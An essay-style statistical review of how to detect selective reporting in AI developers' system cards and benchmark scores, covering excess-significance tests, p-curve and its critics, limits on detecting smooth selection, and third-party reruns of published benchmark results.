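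Simonsohn's objection is weaker for system cards. Readers may well assume that a list of safety evaluations is complete, so they would learn something from evidence that it is not. Regulators have reasons to care about a developer's conduct as well as its model.

His point about the size of the problem carries over better. Suppose 100 studies each have 97% power and all are significant. The probability of that happening without selection is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.048, so the test finds an excess, although only about three failures are missing. Francis answered that the test can't show how many are missing, since the same 100 results could have come from 105 studies of a fairly large effect or 203 studies of a smaller one. This is true, but it is a reason to ask the developer for the missing results rather than to treat the published ones as worthless.

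In *It Does Not Follow*, Simonsohn also accused Francis of selective reporting, calling his critiques "ironically biased by cherry picking" because Francis published the cases in which the test found evidence of bias. Francis admitted that all but one of his published analyses had found such evidence, but argued that each concerned a separate paper and that anyone could test the others. Replication Index similarly argues that choosing which critiques to publish distorts the apparent prevalence of bias but does not invalidate any single p-value. Even so, a reader who sees one accusation needs to know whether the critic tested one paper or 50. *It really just does not follow, comments on Francis (2013)* (2013) asks the developers of such tools to build in safeguards against misuse. A simple safeguard for system cards would be to name the cards in advance and publish the result for every one,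 which is practical because there are few enough of them.

Richard Morey, a psychologist at Cardiff University, objected that bias is a property of a process, not of a particular set of results. People asked to write random zeros and ones usually alternate too often, but someone may still write 011101000, which alternates four times out of a possible eight, the average for a fair coin. The sequence looks fine even though a biased process produced it. Similarly, a system card can pass the test even if its results were selectively reported.

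Morey also showed that a fully reported set of studies can fail the excess-significance test. The test treats the number of studies as fixed in advance, but researchers often decide whether to run another study after seeing the last result. Suppose someone repeats an experiment until it fails and then publishes everything. Any set of five will contain four successes and one failure. With 40% power, the probability of four or more successes under the test's model is only 0.087, so the test will flag every such set even though nothing is missing. Morey (2015) challenged Francis to predict the average number of significant studies in sets of five in a simulation. With 50% power, the test's model gives 2.5, while the repeat-until-failure rule always gives four. Developers may also decide which tests to run based on earlier results, for example by paying for a human trial only when cheaper tests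 have not ruled out a capability.

Van Boxtel and Koch, whose article Francis had also analysed, objected that deciding which experiments test the same hypothesis, and so which results to count, requires knowledge of the field. For system cards, a reasonable guide is the developer's own grouping, since evaluations usually appear under a verdict on one capability. An analyst could test the biology results together and leave out the coding benchmarks.

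Vandekerckhove, Guan and Styrcula (2013), in *The consistency test may be too weak to be useful*, asked whether readers could use the test as a filter. In their simulations, every author reported selectively. Removing the papers that failed the test left the average effect about as exaggerated as before, and a stricter filter made the exaggeration worse. Francis replied that a filter helps when only some papers are biased. Both simulation results are reasons not to treat a pass as proof of honest reporting.

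### What a p-curve measures

Simonsohn preferred to test whether a set of significant results reflects anything real after allowing for selection. In *P-Curve* (2014), Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons examine how p-values below 0.05 are distributed. They discard every non-significant result because researchers publish those so unevenly that the published ones are unlikely to be representative.

If there is no real effect, 5% of p-values fall below 0.05, 4% fall below 0.04, and so on, so each interval of 0.01 gets the same share and the curve is flat. A real effect makes very small p-values more common, so the curve is right-skewed, with its peak near zero and a tail towards 0.05. For example, someone comparing the heights of 100,000 men and women would be far more likely to get a p-value below 0.01 than one between 0.04 and 0.05. At 46% power, there are about six p-values below 0.01 for each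 one between 0.04 and 0.05, and at 79% power about 18.

Some forms of selection make the curve left-skewed. Suppose a researcher studying an effect that does not exist tests the data after every five participants in each group and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. Most of the successful attempts will end with p-values just below 0.05, so the curve will rise towards that threshold. But withholding non-significant studies does not change the curve's shape, because the p-curve includes only significant results. A right-skewed curve is therefore compatible with a great deal of selective reporting, though it is evidence that selective reporting cannot fully explain the significant results.

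To test for right skew, Simonsohn and colleagues divide each p-value by 0.05. The result, which they call a pp-value, is the chance of a p-value at least that small among significant results if there is no effect. Here is the calculation for five invented p-values:

| p-value | pp-value | natural logarithm of the pp-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| 0.004 | 0.08 | −2.53 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 | −1.83 |
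| 0.019 | 0.38 | −0.97 |
| 0.038 | 0.76 | −0.27 |

Fisher's method combines them by adding the logarithms and multiplying by −2, which gives 19.0. If the true curve is flat, this number follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, two for each p-value, and reaches 19.0 or more about 4% of the time. The five results are therefore significantly right-skewed. A cruder test counts p-values below 0.025. Four of the five are below it, but if the curve is flat, each has an even chance of falling there, and four or more will do so 19% of the time, so this result is not significant.

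### P-values for system cards

Few system cards report p-values, so the analyst would have to calculate them, often without published standard errors. For a rule-out evaluation, the natural p-value is the probability of a score at least as low as the reported one if the model's true success rate equals the threshold. With 100 questions and a threshold of 40%, a score of 31% gives a p-value of 0.040, and a score of 32% gives 0.062.

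An ordinary p-curve would therefore discard every score from 32% to 39%, although the developer would count them all as successes. Selection near the threshold would also make these scores in particular too common. A score of 39% has a p-value of about 0.46, so an analyst could raise the cutoff to 0.5 to include nearly all the favourable scores. The analyst would then divide each p-value by 0.5 instead of 0.05.

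For product benchmarks, the p-value could come from comparing one model with another. Suppose a new model gets 78% on 500 questions and its rival gets 70% on a separate set of 500. The standard error of the difference is about 2.8 percentage points, so the gap is 2.9 standard errors and the two-sided p-value is 0.004. If both models answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but cards seldom include the per-question results it requires.

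The curve's meaning also changes. Significant right skew in the rule-out results would be evidence that the model is below at least some of the thresholds, even if the developer hid other scores. It would not be evidence that the developer hid nothing. Left skew would not prove manipulation either. Erdfelder and Heck (2019) argue in *Detecting Evidential Value and p-Hacking With the p-Curve Tool* that other kinds of selection can produce it. Anthropic's cautious practice of reporting the highest score that any snapshot achieved on a biological evaluation could do so. If a model's true rate is at the threshold, reporting the higher of two independent scores means reporting the larger of two p-values, so large p-values become more common than small ones.

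### The 2025 criticism of p-curve

In 2015, Simonsohn and colleagues replaced Fisher's method with Stouffer's, which converts each pp-value into a position on the bell curve before adding them. On the five invented p-values, the two methods nearly agree, giving combined p-values of 0.040 for Fisher and 0.035 for Stouffer. But if the weakest p-value changes from 0.038 to 0.0499, Fisher's result rises only to 0.047, while Stouffer's rises to 0.20. If that p-value rises slightly more, to 0.051, the p-curve leaves it out and Stouffer's method gives 0.009 for the other four, so weakening one result has made the combined evidence much stronger.

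Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, made this erratic behaviour a central criticism. In one example, three studies with test statistics of 4, 3.4 and 1.964 have a combined p-value of 0.048, but rounding 1.964 to 1.96 raises it to 0.198. They also proved that p-curve's use of Stouffer's method is "inadmissible", meaning some other test is at least as powerful in every situation and more powerful in some. They recommend against using p-curve tests in their current form, and would avoid even the original Fisher version until statisticians understand it better.

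Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, accepted that p-curve can behave in these ways but argued that it rarely matters. At 35% power, a study has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of a p-value between 0.04988 and 0.05. When Simonsohn added one such value to simulated sets of about ten, p-curve's power fell by between 0.1% and 5%. Lowering every p-value in a set by 0.001 weakened the combined result in no more than 2.8% of simulations. The p-curve software shows how the result changes when the user drops the most extreme values. Simonsohn prefers Stouffer's method because one mistaken or fraudulent result cannot dominate it. If one p-value is 0.000001 and four are 0.045, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.012 and Stouffer's gives 0.68.

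That defence is reasonable for journal articles with finely graded p-values, but it does not work well for tests with 100 questions. With a threshold of 40%, the highest significant score is 31%. This is the weakest possible significant result, so its exact pp-value is 1, and in Stouffer's method a pp-value of 1 cancels any amount of other evidence. A model with a true success rate of 35% will score exactly 31% about 6% of the time, so this problem is an ordinary one for system cards. The analyst can reduce it by counting only half the probability of the reported score, which lowers the pp-value to about 0.81.

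Morey and Davis-Stober also object to how researchers interpret the test. A significant result means only that at least one study in the set has a real effect, but users often treat it as validating a whole literature. Of 270 p-curve analyses in their review, 84% rejected the flat curve. Simonsohn and colleagues had warned in 2014 that a right-skewed curve does not validate every study, so users are partly at fault. This matters for safety because a developer might run nine evaluations on which the model's true rate is at the threshold and one that is far too hard for it. The hard one could make the curve significantly right-skewed without making the other nine rule-outs any safer.

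### Stricter limits on an honest curve

P-curve's critics want tests based on a precise account of what honest results can look like. *Detecting p-hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2021) provides much of that account. It proves that, for many common tests, the p-curve from honest results never rises as p increases, whatever the distribution of true effects. For t-tests, which compare an estimate with its standard error, the curve must also be "completely monotone", meaning that it falls at a slowing rate and its higher derivatives keep alternating in sign.

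They also found a ceiling on the curve's height. If a study's true effect is h standard errors and the critical value for a one-sided p-value of p is c, the density of p-values at p is

exp(hc − h²/2)

A flat curve has a density of 1. The expression is largest when h equals c, so without selective reporting the curve cannot exceed exp(c²/2), whatever the mixture of true effects. This limit is 3.9 at p = 0.05, where c is 1.645, and 2.3 at p = 0.1.

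The ceiling can reveal selection that tests of the curve's shape miss. If a researcher runs five independent tests of an effect that does not exist and reports only the smallest p-value, the curve still falls smoothly and passes every test of its shape. But its height at p = 0.1 is 5 × 0.9⁴, or 3.3, which is well above the ceiling. Elliott and colleagues reanalysed two large sets of published p-values with their stricter tests and found evidence of selection where existing tests had found none.

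For system cards, the ceiling is more useful than the rule that the curve must not rise. That rule fails for one-sided tests if some true values are on the wrong side of the threshold, as they will be for any model that has a dangerous capability. Suppose a model's true success rate is two standard errors above the rule-out threshold. The model will occasionally score below the threshold by luck, usually by a small margin, so p-values near 0.5 will be about 27 times as common as p-values near 0.05, and the curve will rise steeply even though the developer has hidden nothing.

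The ceiling still holds in that case. By the same reasoning, a score has at most a 38% chance of landing within one standard error below the threshold, whatever the model's true rate, and an analyst could check reported scores against this limit directly. The chance is greatest when the true rate is in the middle of that band. If a set of cards reported 20 independent scores and 12 were in the band, the probability of at least 12 landing there under honest reporting would be no more than about 0.04. The calculation treats scores as continuous, so tests with few questions need an exact version. It also requires accurate standard errors. If repeated runs vary less than the formula predicts, because every run uses the same questions, honest scores can fall in the band more often than the limit allows.

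## The case that selection often leaves no trace

Suppose two developers each run a dangerous-capability test with a rule-out threshold of 40%. The first runs it once and repeats it only if the model scores 40% or more. The second always tests five versions of its model and publishes the lowest score. Both make their models look safer than they are. Because the first developer repeats the test only when a score reaches the threshold, its selection produces a jump there that a caliper test can detect. The second developer's scores are all a little too low, regardless of the threshold, and can look exactly like unselected scores from weaker models.

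Faridani proved that some simple kinds of selection produce the same distribution of published results as honest reporting of larger effects, so no test of those results could detect the selection, however many results there were. This is a more serious objection than the weaknesses of particular tests, which a better test might fix.

### What counts as undetectable

The proof uses the same statistical model as the argument for caliper tests, T = H + Z, where H is the true effect and Z is chance error with a standard deviation of 1. On a system card, H would be how far the AI model's true success rate lies on the favourable side of the threshold, measured in standard errors.

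An analyst sees the results but not the true effects, and so cannot check directly whether anyone selected. The most the analyst can ask is whether some set of true effects would explain the results without selection. The null hypothesis is therefore that a distribution of true effects H′ exists for which

published T has the same distribution as H′ + Z

Faridani says a distribution of published results has an "alibi" if an honest literature could have produced it. Selection is undetectable if it changes the distribution but the new distribution still has an alibi. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate can then flag the selected results no more than 5% of the time, because it would flag an honest literature with the same distribution just as often.

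### Reporting the best of several runs

The simplest example is a researcher who gets two results for the same true effect and reports the larger. Suppose the true effects in the field follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two errors are independent, the reported result is

T = Z₁ + max(Z₂, Z₃)

where Z₁ is the true effect and Z₂ and Z₃ are the errors. Now imagine another field, where the true effects are distributed like max(Z₂, Z₃) and every researcher honestly reports a single result with error Z₁. The sum is the same, so the published results have the same distribution. The average true effect in the first field is zero, but an analyst who accepted the honest explanation would put it at 0.56 standard errors.

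This does not depend on the true effects having exactly that distribution. Suppose a researcher reports the largest of k results, and any two of their errors have correlation ρ. The largest error equals the average of the k errors plus the gap between the largest and the average. The average follows a bell curve with variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/k, which is less than the variance of 1 that an honest error must have. The shortfall is

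1 − ρ − (1 − ρ)/k = (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k)

If the true effects include an independent, normally distributed component with at least this much variance, that component can make up the shortfall. An analyst can then count the gap as part of the true effect and explain the results without selective reporting. The rest of the variation in the true effects can take any form.

The figures below show, in standard errors, how much a researcher gains by reporting the best of k results and how large a bell-curve component is enough to hide that gain.

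| Number of runs | Average gain, independent runs | Standard deviation that hides it | Average gain, correlation of 0.5 | Standard deviation that hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 0.66 |

The gain keeps growing with the number of runs, but modest variation in the true effects, with a standard deviation no greater than 1, is always enough to hide it. Reporting the best of 100 independent runs, for example, would produce a gain of about 2.5 standard errors.

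The second developer in the opening example selects the lowest score instead of the highest. Suppose its model has a true success rate of 43% on a 100-question test, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A single run has about a one in four chance of scoring below the 40% threshold. The lowest of five independent runs averages about 37% and falls below the threshold about three times in four. The developer would probably gain less by choosing among real versions of a model, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. But this correlation also makes the selection easier to hide, as the table shows.

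A variation of 5 percentage points in true success rates is small for a varied set of evaluations, so the condition is plausible for a large collection of system-card scores, but it isn't guaranteed. If every true effect is zero and each researcher reports the largest of eight independent results, the published results have a variance of 0.37. Without selection, the variance would be at least 1, the variance of the errors, so an analyst with enough results could detect the selection even though the curve is smooth.

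Anthropic's cautious practice of reporting the highest biology score from any snapshot also raises scores smoothly, so an analyst could mistake them for the scores of a more dangerous model. Readers can allow for this because Anthropic discloses the policy, and they could do so more precisely if they also knew how many snapshots were tested and how much their scores varied.

### Understating the uncertainty

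A researcher can also keep the same estimate but choose how to calculate its standard error. Several methods are often defensible, and the one with the smallest standard error gives the largest test statistic. Suppose the true effects are all zero and everyone reports a standard error half as large as it should be. Every test statistic doubles, so 33% of results are significant in either direction instead of 5%.

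The doubled results follow a bell curve with a variance of 4. A literature without selective reporting would have the same curve if its true effects followed a bell curve with a variance of 3, because ordinary error adds the remaining 1. A field with no real effects therefore looks like one with many large effects. Faridani shows that this kind of selection is undetectable whatever the true effects are, provided the alternative standard error is unrelated to the chance error in the estimate.

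A developer could also make a result look more secure by counting repeated attempts at the same problem as separate questions. If a test has 45 problems with ten attempts at each, and the model solves each problem either every time or never, the extra attempts add no information and the standard error near a 50% score is 7.5 percentage points. Counting all 450 attempts separately would reduce it to 2.4. With a rule-out threshold of 50%, a score of 46% would then seem to be 1.7 standard errors below the threshold instead of 0.5, which would move it out of the band that a caliper test uses. An analyst can avoid this error by calculating standard errors from the number of problems.

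The choice of standard error is easier to detect if it depends on which side of zero the estimate falls. In *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2024) studied researchers who want a positive effect and pick whichever standard error gives the smallest one-sided p-value. These researchers use a small standard error for positive estimates and a large one for negative estimates, which creates a small jump at zero. On a system card, zero corresponds to the threshold. Favourable scores would move away from it and unfavourable ones towards it, so the jump would be in the opposite direction to ordinary bunching.

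### Publishing what looks convincing

Even leaving results out can be undetectable. Suppose an editor sees each result, estimates the probability that the true effect is large, and publishes the result with that probability. If 100 results have nearly the same value and 70 of them come from large effects, the editor publishes about 70 at random. On average, 49 of those come from large effects and 21 from small ones. An editor who knew the true effects could have published only the 70 that came from large effects. Readers would see the same number of results at that value either way. Since this holds at every value, the two editors' journals would have identical distributions of results.

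In Faridani's example, the true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the editor publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance, given that result, that the true effect is positive. The published results look exactly like a complete record of positive effects, but a third of them come from negative effects. Publishing the correct standard errors would not expose the selection.

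A safety team could behave like this editor without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose it reviews each evaluation before publication and tends to leave out a score when it doubts that the model's true rate is below the threshold. It would be more likely to omit worse scores, but would have no fixed cutoff. Readers would see what looks like a full set of results, each soundly ruling out a true rate above the threshold, although some of the models would be above it.

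Faridani's proof requires the editor's probabilities to be correct, which no real editor or safety team will manage, so it shows that undetectable omission is possible but not that it is common. An editor who followed a fixed rule, publishing every result above some cut-off and nothing below it, would leave a jump, even if the cut-off applied to a careful estimate of the true effect.

These examples limit what anyone can learn about the size of the problem. Nikolay Kudrin, an economist at Queen's University in Canada, has developed a way to estimate the minimum share of published results that selective reporting affected. But Faridani shows that the distribution of test statistics cannot set a maximum for how much selection has exaggerated effects unless the analyst makes specific assumptions about how the selection worked.

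### How much selection chance can hide

Even selection that leaves a trace can be too rare to detect. If a collection contains n independent results and the true effects cover a continuous range of values, no valid test can detect selection when the share of researchers who select is on the order of 1/√n.

Because the true effects are spread out, a slight change in their distribution can reproduce almost exactly any slight distortion that selection causes. A sample of n results is too small to distinguish two distributions that differ by much less than 1/√n. A test that flagged the selected literature more than 5% of the time would therefore also flag some honest literature too often.

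| Number of results | 1/√n | Results affected |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 5 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 |

These figures are orders of magnitude, not exact cut-offs. The theorem describes what happens as collections grow, so it is at best a rough guide for 25 results. The practical limit could easily be several times higher, and crossing it does not guarantee detection. A thousand times as much data would reduce the share of results that selection can affect without being detected only by a factor of about 32.

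The theorem is less of an obstacle when one organisation controls all of the results. In a journal, a few authors may select while most do not, but a developer can apply the same practice to every evaluation on a card. The affected share could then be 100%, far above 1/√n. This larger share makes rerunning evaluations after unfavourable scores easier to detect, because the jump at the threshold will be larger. It doesn't help at all in detecting a developer that reports the best of several versions, if the true rates vary enough.

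### How often the tests succeed in simulations

Elliott and colleagues simulated two ways that researchers might select results. In one, researchers search for a better result only if their first is not significant at the 5% level. In the other, they always try every option and report the smallest p-value. Each simulated literature started with 5,000 p-values, but the tests used only those up to 0.15. The table gives the highest detection rate among six tests when half of the researchers selected results and there were no real effects.

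| What researchers varied | Search only after a non-significant result | Always report the smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Control variables in a regression | 70% | 5% |
| Instrumental variables | 95% | 14% |
| Time lags used for the standard error | 22% | 8% |
| Grouping of data used for the standard error | 24% | 5% |

Each test was supposed to give false alarms 5% of the time, so a detection rate of 5% is no better than chance. With 5,000 results, 1/√n is about 1.4%. The share of researchers who were selecting was 50%, about 35 times as large, yet the tests missed nearly all the literatures in which those researchers simply reported the smallest p-value.

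Always reporting the smallest p-value is the harder of the two habits to detect, and it can also do more damage. When researchers choose among control variables, both habits raise the false positive rate equally, to nearly double the nominal 5% in the worst case. But reporting the smallest p-value exaggerates the estimated effects more, because researchers replace results that were already significant with larger ones. One literature could therefore pass these tests more easily than another even though its estimates are further from the truth.

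Selection can also be harder to detect when each attempt changes the result more. Adding a time lag to the standard error usually changes the p-value only slightly, so researchers who stop as soon as they reach significance end up just below 0.05. A simple comparison of two narrow bands below 0.05 detected this 22% of the time, as often as any other test. When researchers varied control variables instead, the p-values moved further, and the same comparison detected the problem only 8% of the time. Similarly, a developer who adjusts a prompt until a few answers change should leave scores close to the threshold, while one who starts again with a different version of the model may leave them well past it.

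Elliott and colleagues left out caliper tests because an uneven distribution of true effects can cause false alarms. Schneck included them in a comparison of four tests, published in *PeerJ* in 2017. The others were the excess-significance test, a relative of p-curve called p-uniform, and Egger's test, which checks whether less precise studies report larger effects. The comparison simulated about 109 million studies across 100 combinations of conditions, with 100 or 1,000 studies in each literature. Simulated researchers with a disappointing result either collected up to nine more datasets or tried up to seven combinations of control variables.

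With 100 studies and an average amount of selection, Egger's test detected the selection 57% of the time, the excess-significance test 52% and p-uniform 48%. Detection rates for caliper tests ranged from almost zero with a band extending 3% either side of the threshold to 39% with a 15% band. With 1,000 studies, the detection rate rose to about 81% for Egger's test and from 13% to about 64% for a 5% caliper.

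Those figures apply to studies that all measure the same effect, but the evaluations on a system card measure different ones. When Schneck mixed studies with different true effects, the caliper tests still performed well, but the excess-significance test lost about 6 percentage points of power for every 10-point rise in the share of variation due to real differences between studies. That share was 69% in the mixed literatures with smaller studies, which by this estimate would reduce the test's power from 52% to about 8%.

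Schneck's results are optimistic in another way. The simulated researchers tried again only if their first result was not significant or had the wrong sign, and they stopped once they got a significant positive result, which is the kind of selection that leaves a jump. The caliper and excess-significance tests responded only to attempts that crossed the threshold. When more researchers tried and failed, the tests became less likely to detect anything, though failed attempts can still exaggerate the published effects.

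Omission of results that missed a threshold was much easier to detect. When Elliott and colleagues assumed that journals published non-significant results only a tenth as often as significant ones, the highest detection rate for researchers who tried different control variables and always reported the smallest p-value rose from 5% to 99.9%. So the tests can work well when thousands of results are available and publication depends strongly on a known threshold.

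### The reply: compare the results with every honest possibility

Most earlier tests check for one particular symptom, such as a jump, a hump or a curve that is too high. Faridani's own test, called the projection test, checks for an alibi directly. In outline, it works like this:

1. Summarise the distribution of published results as a list of 41 averages, giving less weight to those that describe fine detail.
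2. Work out the same averages for honest literatures. If every study had the same true effect, the results would form a bell curve centred on it, and any other honest literature is a mixture of such curves.
3. Find the mixture that comes closest to the published results. Faridani's program searches a grid of about 3,000 possible true effects.
4. Measure the remaining distance, and resample the data to see how large a distance chance could produce. A larger distance is evidence of selection.

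The resampling uses whole articles, which accounts for the relation between results in the same article. An analyst of AI evaluations could likewise resample whole models.

The test is "consistent", meaning that with enough data it will detect selection whenever the results could not have arisen without it. It is also less sensitive to rounding, because rounding mainly affects the fine detail. Faridani calculates how far rounding could move the results and requires the measured distance to exceed that amount. The recommended procedure discards a result only if rounding leaves its exact value uncertain by more than half a standard error. In the economics data, this removed 7.1% of results, compared with 36.6% under Kranz and Pütz's rule.

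The remaining sample had 19,155 test statistics from 641 economics articles. The projection test found distortions in all four research methods, with p-values from below 0.005 to 0.04 and distances at least 14 times the rounding allowance. It found them even in randomised trials, the relatively clean baseline in the study by Brodeur, Cook and Heyes. The distortions seem to be concentrated near the significance threshold, because when Faridani stopped centring the test on 1.96, it detected them only in randomised trials and instrumental-variable studies.

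On the 17,680 results from medical trials, the projection test gave a p-value of 0.99. This is useful evidence that the test doesn't reject every large collection of real data, but weaker evidence that the trials were honestly reported, because selection that leaves no trace would have produced a similar result. The Cochrane reviews that supplied the data try to include unpublished results, which is some independent reason to expect less selection here.

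Faridani then used the medical data to test the method on known selection. Each simulation drew 1,500 real trials and reported one outcome from each. With honest reporting, the projection test gave false alarms 2% to 3% of the time. When every trial reported the most significant of up to eight outcomes, the test detected selection in 71% to 78% of simulations, depending on how the analyst handled rounding. None of the seven earlier tests Faridani compared it with detected selection in more than 5%. When trials switched outcomes only after a non-significant result, the projection test detected selection about 99% of the time, and the best of the other tests did so 14% of the time.

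Smooth selection is sometimes detectable, and a better test can detect it much more often. But that result required 1,500 trials, all with selection, and the test still missed it in about a quarter of the simulations. The number of scores with published thresholds in several developers' cards would probably be closer to 100 than to 1,500.

The projection test also can't rule out an innocent explanation. If a developer reports the lowest of five scores on every dangerous-capability evaluation, honest reporting on models with lower true success rates could explain the same scores. Another laboratory could check that explanation by running the same evaluations on the same models.

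## The case for measuring again and counting what is missing

A developer that always reports the best of five runs may leave no trace in the pattern of its published scores, but another laboratory can detect this by running the evaluation again. Suppose a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of five runs will average about 2.3 points above the model's usual score. An outside laboratory can find the usual score by averaging many runs, then subtract it from the published score to get the inflation. This method doesn't require a threshold or a theory of what honest results look like.

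The same approach works for omissions. If a developer publishes scores on nine of the twelve benchmarks that its rivals report, an outside laboratory can run the other three. The difficulty is making sure that the laboratory measures the same thing as the developer.

### Eight developers on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made this comparison on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, Epoch AI compared its own score with the published one. It then divided the difference by the standard error of its own score and tested the result for significance at the 5% level.

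| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
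| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

None of the differences came close to statistical significance, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. The Mistral result has no bearing on this conclusion, because Mistral had not published a GPQA score for that model. Epoch AI used another evaluator's score, which Mistral had endorsed.

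Each of these tests could detect only large score inflation. With a standard error of 2.7 points, about the average here, a published score has to differ from Epoch AI's by at least 5.3 points for the difference to be significant. If a developer inflated its score by 2 points, the test would detect it only about 11% of the time.

The seven self-reported scores are more suggestive when taken together. Six of the seven differences are positive, and the average difference is 1.1 points. If positive and negative differences were equally likely, six or more of the seven would be positive 8 times in 128, a one-sided p-value of 0.0625. That is weak evidence of inflation, but with seven comparisons the p-value can fall below 0.05 only if all seven differences are positive.

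The results also limit how large the problem could be. Going by Epoch AI's standard errors, average inflation across these seven models is unlikely to be much above 3 points. Setting such a limit from the published scores alone would require extra assumptions.

A more precise analysis would account for both sides having given the models the same 198 questions. Most of Epoch AI's standard error comes from the chance selection of questions, since another 198 might have been easier or harder. That affects both scores equally, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

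Suppose a model always gets 80% of the questions right, always gets 10% wrong, and gets the remaining 10% right half the time. Its average score is 85%, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, close to Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5. But only about 20 answers can change between runs on the same questions, so a single run's score has a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If both sides averaged 16 runs, the standard error of the difference would be 0.4 points, and an inflation of 2 points would be obvious.

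The real differences are consistent with this. If Epoch AI's standard errors were right for these comparisons, a typical difference would be about one standard error, but the seven differences are typically about half that. Epoch AI could estimate the variation between runs from its own data, but it would also need to know how many runs each developer averaged. In the invented example, reporting the best of four runs would add about 1.2 points, roughly the average excess in the table. A slightly better prompt could also raise a score by that much.

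Close agreement between scores can also arise from how evaluators check their work. Another article from Epoch AI, on why benchmark scores differ, describes how evaluators experiment with different hosts for a model and try to replicate known scores. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score for V4 Pro to rule out errors in its own set-up. This is sensible, but evaluators will look for a bug when their score is ten points below the developer's and will probably stop looking when the scores match. This pulls third-party scores towards self-reported ones, even when the self-reported scores are inflated.

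Rerunning a public benchmark also cannot expose a model that trained on the questions, because it will do well whoever runs the test.

### A larger comparison with a larger gap

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), a project for the research fellowship SPAR, compared 194 pairs of self-reported and third-party scores, each pair for the same model on the same benchmark. The self-reported scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

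The scores came from three public sources. Artificial Analysis supplied 5,031 third-party scores, LLM Stats supplied 2,315 self-reported ones, and Epoch AI's database supplied a mix of 353. The sources often use different names for the same developer, model or benchmark, so a language model grouped the names, as SPAR's *How We Built This* explains. If the model's confidence in a match was below 0.85, it tried three more times, and Donahue's procedure accepted the match only if all three attempts agreed.

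Each pair then received a grade. Gold meant the model, benchmark and method all matched, silver meant one of them was uncertain, and bronze meant the methods were known to differ. Most scores could not be paired because only one source had tested that model on that benchmark.

Donahue acknowledges that only 15 benchmarks had enough data, that a single language model checked the matches, and that the sample covers only models with both kinds of score. The project's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including arbitrary rules for identifying outliers and a bias towards the reasoning variants of models. Many models have a reasoning variant, which spends longer on a question and usually scores higher. Comparing the developer's score for that variant with a third-party score for the ordinary version will show a gap even without selective reporting.

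The gaps are also skewed, with a tail of large positive ones. For example, the overall average would be 5 points if three-quarters of the pairs had an average gap of 1 point and the rest an average of 17. SPAR illustrates its method with a 0.2-point gap for MiMo-V2-Flash on GPQA Diamond and calls this typical of the average. That gap is far below 5 points, but it is in line with Epoch AI's results on the same benchmark. The average for gold pairs alone would be more informative than the overall average, because a much smaller gap there would suggest that mismatched methods account for most of the excess.

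### How settings can produce a gap

GPQA Diamond is relatively easy to reproduce because the evaluator only has to present a question with four answers and record the model's choice. Tests of AI agents are harder to reproduce. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix bugs in real software, depend heavily on the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold altered GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

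Even a short prompt can change a model's benchmark scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt from the developer on three mathematics benchmarks and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. The prompt only told the model to explain its answer, state it briefly and say how confident it was.

Such differences will usually favour the developer's score. Developers know which settings suit their models, while outside laboratories often use one set-up for every model to make the comparison fair. Outside runs can also have cut-off answers and failed connections, which lower the score if the evaluator counts them as wrong. Self-reported scores would therefore probably be higher on average even if every developer chose its settings before seeing any results.

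But choosing settings because they gave the highest score is selective reporting, and the size of the gap doesn't show which of the two happened. An outside laboratory can learn more by running a benchmark under many reasonable settings and seeing where the published score falls. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) did this with six small embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search. They used language models to write roughly 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks and ran every model with every prompt.

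If developers had picked prompts without regard to the results, about half of the published scores should have been above the median. For most of the models, more than half were. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that this need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. It could also reflect real knowledge of what suits the model. Some published scores were far too low. The BGE models did much better on several tasks with almost any prompt other than the default. Still, the choice of prompt could change the rankings. The largest BGE model rose from fifth to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults.

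Most published results have no second score to compare against. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered results for 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, and 98.2% of these had results from only one party. Different organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than 5%. That count does not allow for chance error or show whose score was higher, so it is stronger evidence of poor comparability than of inflated scores.

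### What a missing benchmark can show

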